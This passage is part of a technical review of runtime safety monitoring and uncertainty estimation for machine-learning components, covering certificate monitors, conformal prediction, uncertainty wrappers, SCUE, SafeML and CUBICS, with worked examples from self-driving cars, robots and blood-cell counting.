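An example from Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, shows the process. A robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. Its distance from the target therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, and the proof that it will arrive depends on this. The monitor gives each slip a score of 3/4 and each forward step a score of −1/4, which average zero if a quarter of the steps are slips.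 It then updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × score)

With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875:

| Step | Movement | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slip | 1.375 | 1.38 |
| 2 | slip | 1.375 | 1.89 |
| 3 | forward | 0.875 | 1.65 |
| 4 | slip | 1.375 | 2.27 |

Three slips in four steps are suspicious, but they leave the wealth far below the alarm threshold of 20. If the ground becomes steeper and half of all steps are slips, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the share of slips rises only from 25% to 30%, reaching 20 takes about 1,450 steps with this stake, or about 470 with a stake of 0.27, the best for that share. The share isn't known in advance, so Giacobbe and colleagues set the stake from past scores and divide the wealth among several betting strategies. The limit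 on false alarms holds for any strategy in which the stake is fixed before the next observation.

A monitor can also bet on conformal p-values. For example, it can multiply its wealth by 1/(2√p), which averages at most 1 for ordinary inputs. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies the wealth by 2.9, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. To keep the bets fair with a limited calibration set, the monitor has to add each input's score to the set after betting on it. If fog thickens slowly, foggy images will enter the calibration set and gradually make fog look ordinary.

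### What the 2026 monitors test

Giacobbe and colleagues monitor a certificate instead of comparing inputs with training data. A certificate is a function of the system's state, such as a robot's distance from its target, whose expected change must stay below a set limit. Engineers use certificates to prove that a system will reach its goal or stay safe, but these proofs depend on a model of the world that may be wrong.

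How quickly the monitor detects a failed certificate depends on the size of the violation and where it occurs. In a simulated building that loses 8% of its heat, the certificate failed in only some states. A version of the monitor that gives more weight to past observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Two versions that ignored this similarity raised none. In another system, a controller weakened by 5% violated the certificate at every step, yet each version detected this in fewer than half of the runs. When the controller was weakened by 20%, every version detected the violation in every run. A monitor can therefore raise no alarm for a whole run even though the certificate it checks is invalid.

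Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a safety certificate called a barrier function. This function, B, must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average. If B meets these conditions and starts at 0.02, the system stays safe with probability at least 98%. When B is trained on data, it may violate the last condition in some states, so the monitor tests that condition by betting that B will rise.

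With valid barriers and an alarm threshold of 20, at most 0.9% of runs from any tested starting state raised false alarms, below the limit of 5%. But an alarm only means that the evidence no longer supports the barrier. In one system with added noise, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe.

Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and stopped the arm at the first alarm. Across 180 faulty runs, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 without the stop and 19 with it. Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The share of completed tasks fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

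This result came from a setting that lowers the alarm threshold early in a run, which weakens the guarantee. The nominal false-alarm limit was 10%, but the paper's formula gives a limit of about 27% for this setting. No fault-free run raised an alarm. With a constant threshold, for which the 10% limit holds, the arm left the workspace in 22% of faulty runs, compared with 11% with the lowered threshold.

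The limit also applies to each run separately, because the wealth returns to 1 at the start of each run, so false alarms accumulate again over many runs. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the runs, for example by halving it each time, but this makes the monitor less sensitive in later runs.

### Guarantees under a shift

Monitors can also use conformal methods to predict danger directly. Suppose a model predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle, and the developers have measured its errors in 99 calibration cases. They use the 95th smallest error as a safety margin. If the next case is exchangeable with these, the model's error has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin. Fog or a slippery road can invalidate this guarantee by breaking exchangeability.

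Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee for any shift within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. If the shift changes the probability of any event by at most three percentage points, a margin that fails 2% of the time in calibration conditions will fail at most 5% of the time after the shift, so the developers can use the 98th smallest error as the margin. If the shift could be as large as five points, no finite margin would guarantee 95%. The developers must choose this distance before they know what conditions the car will meet. A small SafeML distance doesn't establish that the shift is within the limit, because SafeML compares the inputs without their true outcomes.

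Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, consider both exchangeability and a bounded shift unrealistic for many deployed systems. They instead use adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the margin after every prediction. If δ is the intended failure rate, δₜ is the rate used to set the current margin, and eₜ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, then

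δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

With δ = 0.05 and a learning rate γ of 0.01, a failure lowers δₜ from 0.05 to 0.0405, which widens the next margin. Each success then raises δₜ by 0.0005, so it returns to 0.05 after 19 successes.

This method makes no assumption about the distribution, but it guarantees only a long-run average. With these settings, the observed failure rate after T predictions differs from 5% by at most 96/T. This bound is useless after 100 predictions, when it is 96 percentage points, and it takes 9,600 predictions to shrink to one percentage point. Even then, all the failures could occur on the same dangerous stretch of road. The monitor also has to observe the true outcome after each prediction, which is possible for a car's position but usually not for the meaning of a road sign.

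Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on a small race car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. They report that adaptive conformal prediction kept its guarantee where other methods, including the robust one, did not. On its own, this method tends to widen the margins after a shift and cause more false warnings, so they also update the prediction model as conditions change. They report that the combination predicted collisions in time, with high recall and less loss of precision.

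They chose to predict collisions because unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure. When they changed the pole's mass in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a small neural network still kept the pole upright on average, although its movements had become very unlikely under the training distribution. But their monitor assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles. That assumption would fail if fog hid an obstacle from the camera.

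## Upper bounds on failure probability from uncertainty wrappers

Conformal p-values can limit false alarms but not how often the model is wrong. An uncertainty wrapper, the separate layer in the earlier speed-limit example, gives each of the model's answers an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the design in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), and Fraunhofer IESE has developed it since. The wrapper neither changes the model nor reads its internals, so a company could put one around a classifier it bought as a sealed product. The wrapper does need information the classifier may not use, such as readings from a rain sensor or a GPS receiver.

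### From a decision tree to separate regions

A wrapper divides uncertainty by its source. Model fit covers the errors that an imperfect model makes even on good inputs. Input quality covers the effect of conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance covers use outside the application scope.

For the first two sources, developers collect images, record the conditions for each one, and mark the model's answer as right or wrong. An algorithm then looks for the yes-or-no question about the conditions, such as "Is it raining?", that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It splits the images by that question and repeats the search within each group. The result is a decision tree whose end points, called leaves, divide the application scope into regions within which error rates are similar. Because the questions concern rain and distance instead of neurons, an expert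 can check whether they make sense.

The developers then count the errors in each leaf again on a separate calibration set. This set has to match real operation, although the images used to grow the tree can contain any amount of bad weather. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, for example, the weather varied uniformly in the training images, while the calibration images followed ten years of weather records. In operation, the wrapper measures the current conditions, follows the tree to a leaf and attaches that leaf's limit to the model's answer.

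### From test counts to an upper limit

Suppose a leaf contains 300 independent calibration images and the classifier got all of them right. Its observed error rate is 0, but 300 images can't show that it never fails. If the true failure probability in this region is p, the probability of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

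(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 right answers and no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true probability were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At the same confidence, the limit after n right answers and no failures is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 right answers. With the same 300 answers, the limit rises to 2.3% at 99.9% confidence and 3.0% at 99.99%.

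If the classifier made k errors, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%. An invented tree with three leaves shows the effect of the sample size:

| Region | Images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rain by day | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Rain at night | 40 | 6 | 15% | 27% |

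The limit for rain at night is far above the observed rate because 40 images are weak evidence. Developers therefore remove leaves with too few calibration images and merge their regions into larger ones. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf in their traffic-sign study. At their confidence level of 99.9%, a leaf with 200 images and no errors would get a limit of 3.4%.

Such a high confidence level was reasonable because their trees could be eight levels deep, which allows up to 256 leaves. With 95% confidence for each leaf, about 13 of 256 limits could be too low. With 99.9%, the expected number is at most 0.26.

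### Adding the risk of leaving the scope

The limits from the tree apply only inside the application scope. To cover all uses, we can split the failure probability into two cases:

p(fail) = p(fail in scope) × (1 − p(out of scope)) + p(fail out of scope) × p(out of scope)

Here "p(fail in scope)" is the probability of a failure given that the model is inside its scope, and "p(fail out of scope)" is the equivalent for outside. Developers can't test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set the failure probability there to 1. This gives an upper bound:

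p(fail) ≤ p(fail in scope) × (1 − p(out of scope)) + p(out of scope)

If the failure probability is at most 1% inside the scope and the probability of being outside it is 2%, the bound is 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.02 = 2.98%. Even a perfect classifier would have a bound of 2%.

Kläs and colleagues apply the rule to their stop-sign detector, which may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They assume that it operates outside its scope 0.05% of the time, an estimate that rises over the years as signs and streets change. They add runtime checks. A monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses in testing, so they claim only that it catches at least 30%, with 99.99% confidence. A GPS check recognises 99% of cases where the car is outside Germany. They assume that these make up half of all out-of-scope uses, so the check catches 49.5% of the total.

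The table shows the highest failure limit from testing that would still meet the target. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that each wrong label hides a missed sign:

| Evidence | Permitted limit from testing | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus the risk of leaving the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus a monitor for missed signs | 0.21% | 0.11% |
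| Plus the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Wrong labels matter more here than any of the runtime checks. For testing alone, they reduce the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

Kläs and colleagues also mention SafeML as a way to recognise out-of-scope use, but they leave it out of the calculation. Developers can't measure what share of out-of-scope inputs such a detector catches without a representative sample of those inputs. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence and call their use in a quantitative argument "questionable".

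### Does SCUE fit the rule?

Farhad and colleagues designed SCUE partly for use in wrappers, which they say need "a continuous scope compliance factor". *Keep your Distance* had already placed SafeML in the same part of the wrapper design. The idea is attractive because a distance between images might detect a redesigned stop sign, which a GPS check can't. It is also compatible with wrappers, since their scope check can use the similarity between current inputs and development data.

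However, the rule requires the probability that the model is out of scope, while SCUE estimates the share of wrong answers. Using SCUE's estimate in the rule can therefore count the same errors twice. Farhad and colleagues fitted their curve to images with fog and frost, both of which occur on public streets in Germany. For a wrapper whose scope is those streets, fog is an input-quality factor that the tree already accounts for.

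Suppose a car drives through fog in Germany, the tree gives a limit of 20% for such conditions, and SCUE is also 0.2. If we use SCUE as the probability of being out of scope, the bound becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 36%. With a true out-of-scope probability of 2%, the bound would be 21.6%. For small values, using the same error estimate as both the tree's limit and the out-of-scope probability almost doubles the result.

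That mistake is cautious, but SCUE can also make the bound too low. Fraunhofer IESE treated the Cityscapes street scenes as entirely outside the person detector's domain, yet the scenes' average score was 0.44. If every image is out of scope, the rule should use a score of 1, which gives a bound of 100%. With a score of 0.44 and a limit of 1% inside the scope, the bound is about 45%. The detector's actual failure rate on street scenes might be lower than that, but nobody has shown that it is, which is why the rule assumes the worst case.

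SCUE also has no confidence level. Its least-squares curve runs through the middle of the calibration batches, so many batches at a given distance have more errors than it predicts. Clipping turns small distances into a score of exactly 0, as happened for seven of the ten ordinary traffic-sign batches in Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration. In the rule, a 0 would mean that the car can't be out of scope, which no finite test could establish, just as 300 right answers don't establish a failure probability of 0.

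The scores also differ in timing. A wrapper can give each image its own limit, while SCUE gives one score to a batch of 50 images. If the car crosses a border halfway through the batch, the images from both countries get the same score.

Developers could instead use the distance as another condition in the decision tree, next to rain and darkness. The tree would count each error once, and its leaves would supply the missing confidence level. This would improve the limits inside the scope but leave the risk outside it unmeasured. A representative calibration set would contain few batches with large distances, so the limits for those would be high. Farhad and colleagues did not test SCUE inside a wrapper, and neither did Fraunhofer IESE in its demonstration.

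### Jumps between regions

A decision tree divides its regions sharply. If it splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the bound on failure probability can change abruptly between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the image hardly changes. Both bounds may be statistically correct as averages over their regions, but a small measurement error can move an image from one region to the other.

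*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* tested five smoother alternatives. A random forest averages many trees with boundaries in different places. A fuzzy tree sends an image down several branches at once, weighting each branch by how close the image is to it. A pedestrian at 8.76 metres might belong half to one branch and half to another. A soft tree does the same with an S-shaped weighting curve. The other two methods average several fuzzy trees or several soft trees.

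The researchers simulated street scenes in CARLA and ran YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector, to find pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They used about 1.2 million cases to build the trees and 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation, with a confidence level of 99.99%. Lower values are better in every column:

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.1218 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
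| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.1380 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

The fuzzy and soft methods gave the smoothest estimates, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree. The study concludes that smoothing involves a trade-off, partly because the alternatives seem far more overconfident.

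The way unreliability is calculated may explain much of that apparent overconfidence. The calculation compares each estimate with the error rate among the cases that share it. A single tree produces few different estimates, so these groups are large. A smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate, and the error rate in a group of one is always 0 or 1. An estimate of 0.3 counts as much too low whenever that one answer is wrong, even if the method is perfectly calibrated. If every case has its own estimate, the unreliability equals the whole Brier score, as it almost exactly does for the soft trees. Grouping similar estimates before the calculation would show how much real overconfidence remains.

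Smoothing has other drawbacks. To understand an estimate from a single tree with hard boundaries, an expert follows one path, but in a fuzzy tree with eight levels, up to 256 leaves can contribute. The blended number also has weaker support than a leaf's own limit. If an image belongs half to a leaf with a limit of 2% and half to one with 10%, the result is 6%, but the developers never tested a separate group of images to which that 6% applies. Some conditions do change abruptly, and the study recommends keeping hard boundaries for those.

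### Traffic signs over time

In Groß and colleagues' test, an extended wrapper learned from a whole series of photographs. It estimated the uncertainty of the majority vote, whose error rate fell to 3.7% by the tenth photograph. Its tree used four additional inputs: the share of photographs that agreed with the current result, the length of the series, the number of different answers so far, and the summed certainty of the answers that agreed.

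The extended wrapper's lowest upper bound on error probability was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and it applied to 65.9% of the cases. A system that needs an error probability below 1% could therefore use about two-thirds of the answers. This bound was less than half the lowest bound from a wrapper for single photographs, and it covered almost twice the share of cases. The Brier score fell from 0.066 to 0.036, and the vote alone lowered it to 0.050. Two of the four facts, the share of agreeing photographs and the summed certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

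The limit of 0.72% depends on how much independent evidence the calibration images contain. The calibration set had 392 original image series. Groß and colleagues made 28 versions of each, with different weather and defects, and used ten images from every version, or 109,760 in total. Versions of the same sign resemble each other, and so do consecutive images. In the worst case, all the images from one original series would succeed or fail together. That would leave only 392 independent tests, which would give a limit of 1.7% at the same confidence even if there were no errors. The appropriate limit probably lies between the two, unless the added weather and defects cause nearly all the errors.

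### Counting blood cells

The same problem affected a medical application of wrappers. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied them to flow cytometry, in which a machine passes blood cells through lasers one at a time and measures the light from fluorescent markers. Four small neural networks identified lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, and three of their subtypes. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 events each.

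Besides the marker readings, the wrappers could use a cell's context, such as how many similar readings the same sample contained and whether the network had labelled neighbouring cells the same way. This helped for natural killer cells, the hardest subtype for the networks, and the best version reduced the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B cells, which the network identified very accurately, the marker readings were enough.

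Jöckel and colleagues then added up the uncertainties to get a range for the number of cells of each type. Suppose a network labels 10,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1%, and 5,000 as something else, each with an uncertainty of 2%. Up to 100 cells in the first group may not be lymphocytes, and the second group may contain up to 100 lymphocytes. The range is therefore 9,900 to 10,100 lymphocytes.

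Samples with visibly wrong counts tended to have wider ranges, so a doctor could use the ranges to decide where to look. In one sample, closer inspection suggested that the network was right and the human labels were wrong. In another, the markers didn't separate two cell types well, so only a new sample or different markers would have helped. But in sample 18, the network mislabelled a cluster of cells and the range was too narrow to include the true count, despite a confidence level of 99%.

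Jöckel and colleagues suspect that dependence between cells contributed to this failure. The calibration set contained about 2.3 million events, but they came from only 33 donors. If an unusual donor can mislead the network about a whole cluster, the number of donors matters more than the number of cells. Even if none of the 33 donors had this problem, we could only conclude, at 99% confidence, that it affects fewer than about 13% of donors.

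These two applications, both from 2023, omitted the part of the wrapper that estimates scope compliance because all their data came from inside the scope. They therefore tested the limits from the tree but not the combination rule. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a separate project in which the institute and the engineering company IAV put a wrapper around an existing AI component.

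DIN SPEC 92005, a January 2024 German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE, which helped write it. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project that contributes to an international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

### Representative data and a defensible scope estimate

Calibration data must still be representative after the scope is divided into regions, because each limit applies to an average over its region. Suppose 90% of the calibration images in a "rain" leaf show light rain, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% show heavy rain, with an error rate of 11%. The average is 2%. If the car moves somewhere where half of the rain is heavy, the average rises to 6%, even though the images still belong to the same leaf and the car is still within its scope. A limit based on the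 old mix could be far too low. Developers could add the amount of rain to the tree, but only if they know that it matters and can measure it on the road.

The estimated probability of leaving the scope is harder to support. Kläs and colleagues suggest combining records of where vehicles have driven with the judgement of experts, who should be pessimistic enough to justify the stated confidence level. If both inputs to the rule were upper limits at 95% confidence, the combined bound would be guaranteed only at 90% confidence, because either input could be too low. An expert's estimate may not have a confidence level that anyone can check.

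This estimate can easily dominate the result. In the earlier example, doubling the out-of-scope probability from 2% to 4% raises the bound from 2.98% to 4.96%. Halving the error limit inside the scope instead would take about 300 more tests without a failure and lower the bound from 2.98% to only 2.49%. More such tests can't bring the bound below the 2% out-of-scope probability, because images from inside the scope don't show how often the car will leave it.

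## Using the score to choose an action

A car must either act on the classifier's reading of a road sign or do something safer, so a system that uses a bounded score still needs a threshold. If the score is an error probability, developers can derive that threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so they don't have to tune it on examples of bad data that may not resemble what the system encounters later.

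### A cut-off from costs

Suppose a fallback, such as handing control to a remote operator, always costs c, and acting on a wrong answer costs e. If the answer is wrong with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of p × e. The fallback is cheaper when this exceeds c, or

p > c/e

Let c, the loss from handing over control, be 1. If the loss from misreading a sign is 5 on an open road, the cut-off is 1/5 = 0.20. If it is 20 near a school, the cut-off is 1/20 = 0.05. With an error probability of 0.1, acting on the reading has an expected loss of 0.5 on the open road and 2 near the school, so the car should act on the reading on the open road and hand over control near the school. The developers don't have to refit the score for this, but the car has to detect where it is to use the right cut-off.

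The losses used to set the cut-off must refer to the same unit as the probability. SCUE estimates the share of wrong answers in a batch of 50 images. If the car acted on each image separately and one handover covered the whole batch, the cut-off near the school would fall from 0.05 to 0.05/50 = 0.001.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Reading 30 as 80 is worse than reading 80 as 70, so e has to be an average over the errors the classifier tends to make. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) aims to estimate the probability that the system will stay safe given its observations so far, which is closer to measuring the harm itself. To do this, its monitors estimate the probability that the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold.

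The rule works only if p is a calibrated error probability. In the earlier invented example, SCUE gave 0.52 where 11% of the answers on the road were wrong. With that score, the car would hand over on the open road, although acting on the reading would have an expected cost of only 0.55. Calibration on average isn't enough. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a person detector could be overconfident about people in bright clothes and still meet its overall quality requirement. It also calls for developers to specify at least one metric for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, with target intervals. Developers who use a lower cut-off near schools should also check calibration on images from near schools.

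A p-value can't replace p. Ordinary batches produce all p-values about equally often, so if a developer used one minus the p-value as the error probability, the car would hand over on 80% of ordinary batches on the open road and 95% near the school. If the car instead handed over whenever the p-value was below 0.05, it would do so on 5% of ordinary batches, whether the classifier misreads one sign in a thousand or one in three.

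Using an upper confidence bound as p makes the system more cautious. In the earlier table of wrapper limits, 6 errors in 40 images gave an observed rate of 15% and a limit of 27%. A car on the open road would keep driving if p were the observed rate, but would hand over control if p were the limit.

When errors are very harmful, the cut-off can be too low to support with any realistic test. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) discusses an aircraft that must decide in time whether to land or abort, and requires the model to assign enough probability to unlikely events. If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as aborting, the cut-off is 0.00001. Showing with 95% confidence that the error probability is below that takes about 300,000 independent tests without an error. SCUE would be especially unsuitable here because it clips small distances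 to a score of 0, which would permit a landing however bad a crash was.

### Slowing down, asking for more data and handing over

Most vehicles have more than one safer option. Suppose slowing down costs 0.2 and prevents half of the harm from a misread sign, while handing over still costs 1 and prevents all of it. Near the school, carrying on has an expected cost of 20p, slowing down 0.2 + 10p, and handing over 1. The cheapest action depends on p:

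| Action | Open road (e = 5) | Near a school (e = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | p below 0.08 | p below 0.02 |
| Slow down | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Hand over | p above 0.32 | p above 0.08 |

If the car can also slow down, it intervenes earlier but hands over control later. Having this option also makes errors in the score less serious, because a small error near a boundary leads to the neighbouring action instead of the opposite one.

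Collecting more data is worthwhile only if the result could change the action. A second batch of images might help if the score near the school is 0.07, just below the threshold for handing over control, but not if it is 0.6. The car still has to act while it collects them, and slowing down also gives it more time to do so.

A score close to a boundary can make the car switch back and forth. Suppose six successive batches near the school have scores of 0.07, 0.09, 0.07, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04. With a single level of 0.08, the car hands over to the operator twice and takes control back twice. If it hands over above 0.08 but takes control back only below 0.05, it does each only once. The operator then stays in control during two batches for which slowing down would have been enough, but the car avoids repeated handovers, which carry a risk of their own that c doesn't include. The gap between the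 two levels should be at least as wide as the normal variation in the score between similar batches.

Filling the batch takes time too. At 30 frames per second, the 120-frame batches from *Keep your Distance* take 4 seconds to fill. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time. If fog begins halfway through a batch, the first entirely foggy batch is complete 6 seconds after the fog begins.

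The monitor can shorten this delay by replacing the oldest frame with each new one and recomputing the score every time. The earlier classifier misreads 2% of clear signs and 60% of foggy ones. If the score exactly matched the batch's expected error share, it would pass 0.05 after 7 foggy frames, or about 0.2 seconds, and 0.20 after 38 frames, or 1.3 seconds. A lower cut-off is therefore more cautious and also gives an earlier warning. In practice, seven foggy frames in 120 would hardly change most distances, and checking 30 times a second creates more chances for false alarms.

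### A platoon that reads speed limits

The safety system by Arshadizadeh and colleagues combines SafeML with graded responses. They simulated a platoon of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at set distances and read speed-limit signs. A Bayesian network, which links variables through tables of conditional probabilities, combines the sign reading with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and sensor quality. It then calculates a probability for each of six states: normal driving (S0), caution (S1 and S2), deceleration (S3), hard braking (S4) and a fallback (S5), in which the system stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

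Arshadizadeh and colleagues criticise earlier platooning methods for relying on yes-or-no conditions, but SafeML's input to their own network is also yes or no. For each image, the monitor calculates a p-value in each of three colour channels by comparing the image with training images of the predicted sign. Under the printed formula, a reading is unreliable if any one p-value is at or below 0.01, but the explanation requires all three channels to deviate. With p-values of 0.005, 0.2 and 0.3, the formula flags the image and the three-channel rule doesn't. The explanation also describes a p-value *above* 0.01 as significant, and its next sentence refers to only one channel. The published examples can't show which rule the program used, because they cover only two misread signs and all six p-values are printed as 0.0000.

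The paper reports 16 cases with and without SafeML, all with the same distances and sensor settings. The network produced only four different sets of probabilities:

| SafeML flag | Speed, compared with the limit as read | S0, fully safe | S3, elevated risk | S5, model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Within it | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| None | Above it | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
| Out-of-distribution | Within it | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
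| Out-of-distribution | Above it | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

Without SafeML, the network's most probable state was "safe" whenever the vehicle kept to the limit that the classifier had read, even if the classifier had misread the sign. A flag from SafeML was enough to make S5 the most probable state, even though speed, distance and sensors all looked normal. These results depend on the network's conditional probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain where those come from.

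In the ten cases with SafeML, the monitor flagged all six signs that the classifier misread and two of the four it read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable because the fallback isn't disruptive. Ten selected cases can't establish a false-alarm rate, but there is reason to expect a high one. The monitor compares the pixels of one photograph with those of many photographs taken in different light. A single photograph will often have a narrower range of brightness than the whole collection, even if the sign is easy to read.

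Choosing the most probable state also ignores how bad each outcome would be. In the first row, S0 is the most probable state at 42.5%, but S2 to S5 together total 43.8%. A system that weighed the disadvantages of braking against the harm of a collision might slow down here.

A continuous input would remove the jump at p = 0.01, where the probability of S5 rises from 4% to 54%. If q is the probability that the reading is unreliable and the vehicle keeps to the limit, mixing the two corresponding rows gives

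P(S5) = 0.041 + 0.5 × q

At q = 0.3, S5 has a probability of 19% and S0 has a probability of 30%. S5 becomes the most probable state when q reaches about 0.43. The p-value can't serve as q, for the same reason it can't serve as an error probability. SCUE could provide q if the developers redefined the variable as "the reading is wrong" and re-estimated the conditional probabilities, but SCUE needs a batch, while this monitor judges single images.

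*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) adds the model's own uncertainty to a Bayesian network. It estimates this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. This variation must be calibrated before it can be used as an error probability.

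### How much evidence lies behind a score

A score of 0.3 might come from 3 errors in 10 cases or from 3,000 in 10,000. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, preserve this difference by using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, the three parts are

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

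They always add up to 1. The expected probability of success is belief + a × uncertainty, where a is the probability assumed before any evidence, normally 0.5. The two cases then look like this:

| | 3 errors in 10 | 3,000 errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Belief that an answer is right | 0.583 | 0.6999 |
| Disbelief | 0.250 | 0.2999 |
| Uncertainty | 0.167 | 0.0002 |
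| Expected error probability | 0.333 | 0.300 |

For a single decision, the cost rule depends only on the last row, and a cut-off of 0.20 leads to the fallback in both cases. The uncertainty matters when developers decide whether to collect more data. At 95% confidence, the true error probability could be as high as 61% in the first case but only 31% in the second, so more tests could change the decision in the first case but would rarely do so in the second.

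CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keeps an opinion for each. When the current situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations by probability. With an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 failures to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. This is simple, but it makes the estimated failure rates for the two situations closer than they should be. If the component fails in 50% of cases in rain and 5% in dry weather, Bayes' rule would attribute about 98% of that failure to rain.

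Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then trained YOLOv12, a 2025 object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and counted the people it found and missed in the validation images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
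| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25.0% |

The pooled figure does not show the detector's poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations according to how often each occurs, the expected share of people found was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times the pooled uncertainty. They list fog at dawn among the situations that need more testing because the data are scarce. But the 22 cases already support a stronger conclusion, which is that if the cases are independent, the detector finds at most about 42% of people there, at 95% confidence, far below its result in clear daylight.

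The assumption that cases are independent is doubtful, because one photograph can show several people. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cases, so 22 people in two photographs count as much as 22 people in 22 photographs. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster and that missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant, half-hidden one. This difference in severity matters for the cost rule, because the detector missed 35% of people even in clear daylight. If every miss counted equally, a car with a cut-off of 0.20 would never use the detector.

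CUBICS avoids an extreme estimate when there is only one case. The detector missed the only truck photographed on a foggy night, so its observed success rate is 0, but CUBICS gives an expected rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. All of that 0.33 comes from the assumed starting value, because the belief is 0. The starting value matters less with more data. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the result for fog at dawn from 21.7% to 28.3%, and the result for clear days by less than 0.1 percentage points.

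Mistakes about the situation are more dangerous. Herd and colleagues moved part of the evidence from clear days to fog at dawn and found that the estimates for fog rose. By their own formula, the uncertainty must fall, because it depends only on the number of cases, though they write that it rose as well. Moving 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, would raise the expected share found in fog from 25% to 51% and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look better supported.

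The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. The method never discounts old evidence, so it can miss a gradual decline. It gives no estimate for situations that nobody defined.

### The case for testing one cut-off

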